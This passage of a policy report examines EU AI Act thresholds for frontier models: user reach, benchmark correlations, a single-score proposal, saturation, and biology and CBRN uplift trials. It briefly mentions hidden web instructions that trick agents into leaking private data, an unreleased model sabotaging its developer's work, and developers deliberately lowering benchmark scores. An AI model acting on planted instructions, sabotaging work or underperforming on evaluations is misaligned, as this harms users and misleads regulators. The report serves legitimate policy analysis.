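A regulator would add up the reports for each model. The developer's own count can miss many users, because one API customer may be a company with millions of users of its own. Suppose a model has 2 million users on its developer's website and 5,000 API customers, one of which runs an app with 4 million users. The developer would report about 2 million users, and the app company's report would bring the total to about 6 million. This would count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

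Download counts, search traffic and other public signs of popularity don't show how many people use a model in a given month. Surveys wouldn't work well either, because most people don't know which version of a model they are using. The regulator therefore has to rely on the companies for user numbers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it doesn't, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York.

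Röttger and colleagues leave the exact threshold open but suggest that reach should matter only when a model has millions of users. Annex XIII presumes high impact at a far lower number, 10,000 business users, and also counts businesses that have access but don't use the model. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a threshold closer to the one they suggest, with extra duties for online platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

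### Which risks grow with reach

Röttger and colleagues are concerned mainly with harms from bias. A model might lean towards one side whenever people ask about a political issue, repeat stereotypes about women in the stories it writes, favour American customs, or give misleading answers about climate change. Each answer has a small effect, but across millions of users even a model that isn't especially capable could shift public opinion.

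For harms such as bias, the number of users is a much better guide than compute. A weak model with 50 million users can spread more bias than a far more capable one with 5,000. But the number of users doesn't show how biased a model is, so a regulator would still have to test for that.

Reach also indicates how much damage a fault or an attack could do. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of hidden instructions on web pages that trick AI agents into revealing private information. If businesses and government agencies all rely on the same model, one such weakness could cause failures across the economy, even if the model has no dangerous capabilities. Röttger and colleagues, by contrast, think reach alone couldn't plausibly cause a catastrophe. They consider harms from reach less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but almost certain to be happening already.

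The number of users a model has is a poor guide to its risk of deliberate misuse. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would look for the model most able to help them, which might be a specialised tool with a few hundred users. If one person in ten million wanted to make such a weapon, we could expect about ten of them among a model's 100 million users, and probably none among another model's 10,000, only if they chose models at random. Röttger and colleagues also leave out people who run a downloaded model privately, which someone planning an attack has good reason to do.

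The number of users doesn't track the risks of unreleased models. A company may use a new model internally for months before the model has any outside users. During that time, the model could sabotage the company's work, or someone could steal it.

Of the three measures, the number of users probably adds the most information beyond compute, because a model's popularity depends on price, marketing and the products that contain it as well as on its abilities. Nobody outside the companies can check how closely user numbers and compute are correlated, since very little public data exists on how many people use each model.

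Adding reach as a trigger might also require different duties. Röttger and colleagues found that a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can meet the upper tier's obligations, concentrated on risks from the most advanced capabilities. Most of the draft's duties were general enough to cover bias too, but protecting a popular model's parameters from theft would not affect the political slant of its answers.

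## Why many benchmark scores behave like one number

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, whereas compute, parameter counts and revenue mostly measure the resources behind it. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so a rule that used a dozen benchmarks would give a regulator much less information than a dozen separate facts about each model. The single dimension along which the scores rise and fall together is called the general capability factor.

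### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other fields. For each pair, it ranked the models tested on both benchmarks by their score on each, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs was 0.73.

The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, a surprisingly small difference. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, so the correlation for any one pair may be quite inaccurate.

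### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis is a standard way to find how many numbers per model are needed to summarise a table of scores. The table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst first standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't count for more than the others.

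The method then finds a set of weights, one for each benchmark, that makes the weighted sum of scores vary as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the variation. This weighted sum is the first principal component. The second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first. The process continues until there are as many components as benchmarks.

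If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8, the first principal component of their standardised scores holds 90% of the total variation. It gives the benchmarks equal weight, so it ranks models in the same way as their average standardised score. The second component is the difference between the two standardised scores and holds the other 10%, which the average leaves out.

For K benchmarks that all have the same correlation r with each other, the first component's share is

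share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With 15 benchmarks and a pairwise correlation of 0.73, the first principal component explains about 75% of the variance in scores. It would explain 25% even with four completely unrelated benchmarks, so a large first component is weaker evidence that scores move together when there are few benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind Epoch's own capability index. The first component explains about half the variance. Its weights on the main benchmarks are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it is close to a plain average of the scores. When Epoch compared the components with those from random data of the same shape, the second was borderline and the later ones looked like noise.

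Half is less than the formula suggests, probably because this set of tests was more varied and included video and computer-use tests. Epoch also had to estimate many missing scores from similar models. Studies with more uniform data find a larger share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, finds 79% for twelve benchmarks, using scores from July 2026. Both studies use data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests every model in the same way.

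These shares are high even compared with those in human intelligence testing, where the idea of a general factor began. The first component of a set of human cognitive tests typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, Epoch AI notes, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. Few tests can therefore compare a model from 2021 with one from 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, even though no model has taken them all. Its formula is

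expected score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Each model has one number, its capability. Each benchmark has two: its difficulty, and a slope that determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should get sigmoid(0.08 × 4.6), or 59%, on WeirdML and sigmoid(0.21 × 4.6), or 72%, on ARC-AGI. For a model at 140, the expected scores are 39% and 25%. ARC-AGI separates models near its own level much more sharply, but it is less able to distinguish between models far above or below that level.

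Epoch's software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using models tested on several benchmarks to link easy tests to hard ones. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not compute or release dates, so any rise in the index with compute is not built into the method.

The index assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, say is "of course not the case". It therefore can't prove that ability is one-dimensional. A better test is how well it predicts scores on individual benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. It also accounted for 85% of the variation in models' time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), which measure how long a task they can complete.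 The median individual benchmark accounted for 62%.

The prediction errors followed a pattern by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The second component in Epoch's analysis shows a similar split. Models score high on it when they are better at agentic tasks than at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all Claude models, hence its name, "Claudiness". The pattern had partly faded by May 2026. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models were still unusually good at software engineering, but that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general level in mathematics.

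A single index works worst for specialised models. Epoch AI points out that a model can be very capable in its own field and still get a low ECI. The score also depends on which benchmarks the index includes, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests.

### Why release dates inflate the correlations

Two benchmarks can be strongly correlated just because both sets of scores rise over time. Suppose that old models average 20% on each of two tests and new models average 80%. Within each generation, scores have a standard deviation of ten points and are uncorrelated between the tests. With equal numbers of old and new models, the gap between generations contributes 30², or 900, to each test's variance and to the covariance between the tests. The scatter within generations adds 10², or 100, to each variance but nothing to the covariance.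 The correlation across all the models is therefore 900/1,000, or 0.9.

In an example from Epoch, the models with results on METR's time-horizon test range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two the same way. By contrast, Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough in ability that another benchmark might well rank them differently.

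Zhu tried to remove this effect by using each model's release date to predict its score on each benchmark, then repeating the analysis on what was left over. The first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample had only 96 model configurations, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When he counted each underlying model only once, the drop was 24 points. Release dates probably account for some of the general factor, but a large factor seems to remain among models of the same age.

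Controlling for date also removes real progress, as Zhu says, because later models have better data and training methods. A regulator comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 one wants to count that progress. But a regulator deciding which of this year's models belong in the upper tier needs the correlation among those models, which is lower than the headline figures.

Differences in model size can also make benchmark scores correlate. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, expected the first component to be a proxy for model size. According to Zhu's summary, a single factor in Kearns's data tracked parameter count, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjustment for scale. A general score therefore partly measures what a regulator could already learn from a model's size or compute.

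### One ability or many that improve together

Nobody knows why one factor dominates. Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Because customers want models that can do everything, developers improve all of these abilities at once, so benchmark scores would look much the same as in the deep world.

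There is some evidence for each world. Early language models became better at many tasks just by learning to predict ordinary web text, which fits the deep world. The Claude pattern fits the contingent one, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become equally good at advanced mathematics. Epoch considers this weak evidence and gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries. A cleaner test would be whether the general factor predicts scores on an unusual task that no developer has trained for, but outsiders don't know what developers have trained for.

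Krakauer's results also point towards separate abilities. On four older benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The two groups contained just eight and four models, and Krakauer treats the change as provisional. Saturation may account for part of the drop, because once most models are near the top of a test, small random differences decide their order. Zhu's sample is larger and more recent, and it still has one dominant factor.

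Zhu also measured how much information a second or third number adds. He left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks that resemble paid work, the average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This small gain reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted worse overall.

For practical purposes, one number captures most of what current benchmarks measure. Whether it will continue to do so depends on why the scores correlate. If they correlate only because developers improve all skills together, the correlation will last only as long as developers keep doing that. A developer could train a model heavily on one hazardous skill while barely changing its general score, so regulators would still need tests for specific hazards.

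### A single score for the EU's upper tier

The EU's AI Act calls for benchmarks to help identify models with "high-impact capabilities", but the Commission hasn't yet specified any. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) shows how one score could identify these models. The study, written for the EU's Joint Research Centre, doesn't represent the Commission's position.

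Under this proposal, a regulator would choose a varied set of benchmarks that are widely accepted, public, cheap and quick to run, and not yet saturated. As a rough guide, each test should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take a skilled person no more than three days. The regulator would run the tests on many models, calculate the first principal component and use its weights to score new models. It would then pick a reference model it considers to be on the border of the upper tier. Any model scoring at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities.

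Hobbhahn and colleagues demonstrated the method on 33 models and four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, the academic benchmark that Mertens and colleagues also used
- GPQA-diamond, 198 science questions at graduate level
- MATH-level-5, the hardest problems in a collection from US mathematics competitions
- HumanEval, a set of fairly simple programming tasks.

They also suggested two tests of AI agents, on software repair and machine-learning engineering, but left them out of the example. The resulting formula is

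score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

where M, G, L and H are the model's results on the four benchmarks in the order listed, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. A model with average results for the group scores 0, and a perfect model scores 4.90.

After standardisation, each benchmark contributes between 23% and 26% of the total, so the weights are more equal than they look. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight because models' results on it were less spread out, so a one-point difference means more. Hobbhahn and colleagues say a simple average would probably rank the models in much the same way, and offer it as an easier alternative.

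They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustrative reference model. It scored 73.5% on MMLU-Pro, 43.9% on GPQA-diamond, 47.6% on MATH-level-5 and 90.2% on HumanEval, which gives

(2.60 × 0.735) + (3.27 × 0.439) + (2.30 × 0.476) + (1.98 × 0.902) − 5.25 ≈ 0.98.

The study's own table lists 0.993, and the cut-off is 0.99. The small difference comes from rounding in the published weights. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, reach the cut-off.

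The regulator could save money by ruling out weak models early. In the study's illustration, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, such as GPT-4o mini with 63.2%, needs no further tests. Of the remaining models, only those that score at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5 have to take the more expensive tests.

### How robust the score is

The first three components of the four-benchmark table explain 69%, 18% and 6% of the variance. By the equal-correlation formula, a first-component share of 69% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.59 between the benchmarks. That correlation is strong, but the first component still leaves almost a third of the variance unexplained.

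Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the ranking with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Thirty-three models make 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.913 means 23 pairs are in opposite orders in the two rankings.

*How closely the ranking matched the original after each change*

| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random error added to every result, standard deviation 2.5 points | 0.97 |
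| Random error added to every result, standard deviation 5 points | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Weights calculated without 20 of the 33 models | 0.98 |

Removing any one of the four benchmarks hardly changes the ranking of models because the scores are correlated. A rule that listed all four would sort models in nearly the same way as a rule that listed three, though it would look more thorough.

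Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes. That seems fair for the ranking as a whole but too confident for a legal cut-off. Most of the 528 pairs of models have scores far apart and would keep their order under almost any test, but small differences can decide the tier of a model near the cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just under the cut-off, and four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond would have put it above.

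The reference model's results are uncertain too. On *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard from the independent testing company Vals AI, two versions of GPT-4o scored 50% and 54%, compared with 44% in the EU study. Using 50% in the formula raises the cut-off to about 1.20. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, at 1.11, would then drop out of the tier even though its own scores would be unchanged.

Hobbhahn and colleagues call their example a proof of concept with "many known failures" and say a real version would have to be far more rigorous. They filled in a few missing results statistically. They warn that the components are hard to interpret and may change as models and benchmarks do. They leave open whether the method is suitable for classifying models under the Act.

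The most striking failure is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that came 31st out of 33, with a score of −2.66. It kept running out of tokens before it could submit an answer, and it scored 7% on GPQA-diamond, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on a similar set of benchmarks, R1 shared first place. A rule that relied on the faulty run would have put one of the strongest models of its time in the lower tier.

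R1 may not be the only case. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, scored 80.5% on HumanEval but less than 3% on each of the other tests. In the same table, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scores 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Such entries probably lower the first component's share, since they weaken the correlations between benchmarks for reasons unrelated to ability.

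Developers might also lower a score on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower a score. If the regulator got a better result with the same method, the regulator's figure would count. They add that a poor score is bad publicity. This deters a company that wants customers, but less so when its model is just above the threshold, because the score would need to drop by only a point or two.

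### Where the score and the compute threshold disagree

Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 make a good comparison because their developers published enough information to calculate training compute without relying on outside estimates that are themselves based on benchmark scores. The table uses the compute figures given earlier. The Llama figure comes from Erben and colleagues, and the DeepSeek-V3 figure comes from DeepSeek's own parameter and token counts.

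*Two 2024 models under the two rules, with benchmark results from Hobbhahn and colleagues*

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.2% | 76.3% |
| GPQA-diamond | 35.9% | 55.1% |
| MATH-level-5 | 45.2% | 66.2% |
| HumanEval | 82.9% | 88.4% |
| Combined score | 0.52 | 1.83 |
| Upper tier with GPT-4o as the cut-off (0.99)? | No | Yes |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
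| Upper tier with the 10²⁵ FLOP presumption? | Yes | No |

The two rules give opposite answers for both models. Changing the compute threshold can't make them agree on both, because any threshold low enough to include DeepSeek-V3 also includes Llama, which took more than eleven times as much compute. Reweighting the benchmarks wouldn't reverse the ranking either, since DeepSeek-V3 did better on all four.

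Measurement error is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Llama would have had to score almost five percentage points higher on every benchmark to reach the cut-off, and DeepSeek-V3 about eight points lower on every one to fall below it.

The disagreement depends partly on which reference model is used. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o arbitrarily, based on the situation in February 2025, and wrote that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July. If the cut-off were the score of o1-preview, the early version of o1 in their table, only o1-preview and o3-mini would be in the upper tier by benchmark score. DeepSeek-V3 would then be in the lower tier under both rules, while Llama would still be in the upper tier only because of its compute.

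The score is closer to the Act's standard, which is the level of the most advanced models, and DeepSeek-V3 came much nearer to that level than Llama did on these tests. But neither result shows that either model was dangerous. The score is also available only after training, whereas Meta could have calculated beforehand that its model would pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

### How saturated the four benchmarks are now

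These comparisons are now out of date. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA-diamond on new models because the results have saturated. By September 2026, its leaderboard for the benchmark had 26 entries above 90%, and the best was 95.5%. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scored 69%, above the 55% that Vals AI recorded for the original DeepSeek-V3.

Scores on the other three benchmarks are similarly high. In the EU study's table, o3-mini already scored 95% on MATH-level-5 and 97% on HumanEval. Vals AI stopped accepting new models on its *MATH 500* leaderboard, which covers a related set of mathematics problems, after the top score reached 96.4%. The top score on MMLU-Pro had reached about 90% by January 2026.

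*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a saturation index from 0 to 1, which is high when the gap between the first and fifth models' scores is small compared with statistical noise. On Vals AI's GPQA-diamond leaderboard, that gap was 1.5 points, or about three questions, which gives an index of about 0.97, in the highest of the paper's five bands.

The EU formula would have trouble separating today's leading models. A model that scored 90% on MMLU-Pro and 95% on the other three benchmarks would get about 4.3, and the maximum is 4.9. The cut-off at GPT-4o's level would also include many models that are far from the most advanced.

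Hobbhahn and colleagues expected this and recommended updating the benchmarks, the cut-off and the test instructions every six months. That may be barely often enough. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, including 43% of those less than two years old. Keeping the questions secret didn't seem to help, although only eight of the 60 had private test sets. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones.

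New benchmarks also change the scale. A score of 0 means average for the models in the current table, so a 1.5 from one edition isn't comparable with a 1.5 from the next. A regulator could link the editions through models that appear in both, much as Epoch's index links old and new benchmarks. But Epoch warns that new data can slightly shift the values of older models. A model close to a legal cut-off could then change tier even though the model and its test results had stayed the same.

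## Whether dangerous capabilities follow general ability

A regulator who judges danger by general benchmark scores or training compute assumes that hazard tests would rank models in much the same order as general ability does, and also that models become dangerous at a particular general score. There is good evidence that tests of hazardous knowledge rank models in this order, but almost none that any general score marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

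### Hazardous knowledge and general ability in 2024

The best-known test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It tests knowledge related to weapons, not the ability to make one.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks, including WMDP, measure anything besides general ability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

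They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks and used the first principal component, which explained about 71% of the variance, as each model's capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, between that score and each safety benchmark. For the 21 models whose training compute they could find or estimate, they also calculated the correlation between compute and each safety benchmark.

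*Spearman correlations with WMDP accuracy in Ren and colleagues' data*

| WMDP subject | With general capability | With training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Ren and colleagues print these figures with minus signs, because they gave models a higher safety score for knowing less.

In 2024, either a general score or an operation count would have predicted the WMDP ranking fairly well. The average correlation between two ordinary capability benchmarks in the same data was only 0.68. That comparison slightly overstates how closely WMDP followed general ability, since a combined score has less random noise than a single test, but WMDP still behaved much like another test of general knowledge. By contrast, resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards, had much weaker correlations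 with capability, from −0.28 to −0.43.

Even with a correlation of 0.88, about one pair of models in six would rank in opposite orders on the two measures if both sets of scores followed a bell curve.

As with ordinary benchmarks, testing a wide range of models also raises the correlation. These models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. If a regulator had to compare models whose general scores were spread only a third as widely, with the same scatter in WMDP scores at each level of ability, the correlation of 0.88 (treated as an ordinary correlation) would fall to about 0.5.

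### Whether the pattern still holds

Newer data suggests that dangerous capabilities do follow general ability, though no recent study repeats the 2024 test exactly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They put WMDP in a group called "unsafe behavior", along with a test of sycophancy and a test of attitudes linked to advanced AI risk. Models that did better on capability benchmarks tended to get worse safety results in this group.

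Desai and colleagues also looked at answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, once using a single ability score for both benchmarks and once using a separate score for each. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate ability scores improved the predictions by only 0.016 when one benchmark came from the unsafe-behaviour group and the other tested capability, and by 0.012 when both tested capability. The unsafe-behaviour tests were therefore almost as easy to predict from general ability as the capability tests were.

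The main findings held for models released before and after October 2024. But these figures cover the whole group of benchmarks, so they don't measure how closely scores on WMDP alone follow general ability.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models from four families on chemical and biological hazards. Hazardous knowledge rose within every family over 41 months of releases, which is consistent with it following general progress. However, knowledge correlated only weakly to moderately with how well a model resisted misuse and with how usable its harmful answers were when it complied. The correlations among the three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. Even the highest has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.86, because 12 models are too few to show much about how strong the links are.

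WMDP may also be getting so easy that it no longer separates strong models. Amazon's Nova Premier scored 84% on the biology questions and 66% on the chemistry questions, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). Those scores were only two and three percentage points higher than those of Nova Pro, a less capable Amazon model. The gap was wider on two benchmarks that involve laboratory procedures.

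None of these newer studies compares hazard scores with training compute. Ren and colleagues' figures predate reasoning models, and developers have since made large gains from methods that add little compute. Compute has therefore probably become a worse predictor of hazard scores, as it has of general ability scores.

### Why a good ranking doesn't locate a danger line

Suppose a regulator classifies a model as dangerous if it enables at least ten more novices in every hundred to complete a hazardous task. The table below shows four invented models and two invented sets of trial results.

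*Extra successes per 100 novices in two invented cases*

| Model | Hazard test score | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 40% | 0 | 2 |
| X | 55% | 1 | 12 |
| Y | 70% | 2 | 25 |
| Z | 85% | 4 | 40 |

The hazard test ranks the models perfectly in both cases, with a Spearman correlation of 1. But no model is dangerous in case A, while three are in case B. Because the test scores are identical, the regulator needs a trial of what people can do with the models to find out which case is real.

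Jin and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own scoring. They used an AI model to judge answers and compared its marks with those of three human experts. For the usability of harmful answers, the judge's ranking correlated at 0.63 with the experts', but its marks were 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. If the danger line were 60, an answer the experts marked 45 would get about 63 from the judge and cross it. They therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

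A danger threshold based on uplift depends on who the users are, what they could do without the model and which step of the task is hardest, none of which a model score measures. A single score could still work as a rough marker if the help a model gives rose predictably with it. The best evidence on whether it does comes from biology.

### Biology tests that models pass and experts fail

Models overtook human experts on written biology tests some time ago. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the leading model's accuracy as 43.8%, against 22.1% for the experts.

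Agentic tests are closer to real work because the model has to produce something usable. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, gave eight leading models software tools and three kinds of task:

- designing pieces of DNA that join into a longer sequence
- getting DNA orders past suppliers' safety checks
- writing code for a laboratory robot.

They also recruited experienced biologists who could program, and gave them up to five hours per task without AI. Between 9 and 13 experts attempted each task, and their average scores were 33%, 22% and 20%. Every model tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. In a separate laboratory check, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the robot code while a person ran it and reported error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts.

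Three of the models refused every attempt at the task about safety checks, so their results don't show whether they could have done it. Such refusals make the test less useful on the most sensitive subjects for finding the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

Beating experts on such tasks does not by itself show that a model is dangerous, because the tests don't measure uplift, which depends on what a person can do with the model's help.

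### The same models in two trials of novices

Two studies of novices in 2025 used many of the same models, including o3 and versions of Gemini 2.5, and got very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten participants without a science background alternated between having access to models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, each worked under only one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

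Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), with accuracy of just over 17%, compared with about 5% without models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts scored 22%.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the models scored 61% alone, while novices using them scored 42%. A model's own score can therefore overstate how much a novice gets from it. On one long virology task, novices with models did no better (53%) than those without (58%). The researchers had given both groups the most important scientific paper, which may have left the models less to add. That task also had problems with prompts and refusals.

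In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without instruction, on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the companies' safety filters were switched off.

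The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have reduced the chance of success, left it unchanged or more than doubled it.

Other results weakly suggest a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 steps. In an analysis planned after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

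For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35. Given the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that would mean about two extra successes per 100 novices, or nine at the upper limit. A regulator with a threshold of ten extra successes per 100 would probably conclude that these models were below it, but one with a threshold of two couldn't tell whether they were.

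The two studies tested different people on different tasks, so the laboratory setting may not explain the whole difference in results. Even so, a given model would have had about the same general score in both studies, and a regulator couldn't have used that score to predict a large benefit on computer tasks and little or none in the laboratory.

### What forecasters expected

Experts didn't predict the laboratory result well either. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts for the core tasks were 12% with the internet and 27% with models, while the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

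The forecasters may still have been right about the size of the benefit, though. Their forecasts imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval, and so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. But they clearly misjudged how hard the work was, and that error alone would be enough to put a danger threshold in the wrong place.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models' high test scores didn't bring participants more success. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent never uploaded an image, for example, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. The models also often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials.

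These results could understate the current danger, because the trial ended in August 2025 and models have improved a great deal since. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that researchers have exaggerated the importance of hands-on skill, and that current models can accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. The results could also overstate the danger, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine every step into one project. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

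### One model, four weapon domains

Amazon's researchers ran the clearest test of a danger threshold, because they defined the threshold numerically. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some could use one of Amazon's unreleased models, some had only ordinary internet access, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts marked the plans without knowing how each was produced.

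An improvement counted as material if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the marking scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. The experts also judged whether the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. The model passed that test if at least 10% of the plans were that good.

*Results for the same model in four domains*

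| Domain | Plans with expert-level instructions | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The model passed the expert-level instruction test in all four domains but provided material uplift in only one. The quality of its instructions therefore didn't determine how much it improved on ordinary internet research. The chemical and radiological results are the clearest evidence, because the share of expert-level plans was almost identical in those two domains.

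The model had the same general score and training compute in all four domains. A single danger threshold based on that score would have been wrong for three domains if the model scored above it, and wrong for the radiological domain if the model scored below it. A regulator could set a separate threshold for each domain, but would need trials like this one to know where to set them.

The thresholds would still depend on judgement. Gupta and colleagues note that one chemical result came close to its threshold, so a slightly lower cutoff might have changed the outcome. Nobody carried out the plans, so the marks reflect experts' opinions of what would work. After Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, the model no longer crossed the thresholds when retested, though its general ability may have barely changed.

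Earlier planning trials found no significant effect, but with older models and fewer participants.

*Published trials comparing people with and without a model*

| Trial | Participants and task | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
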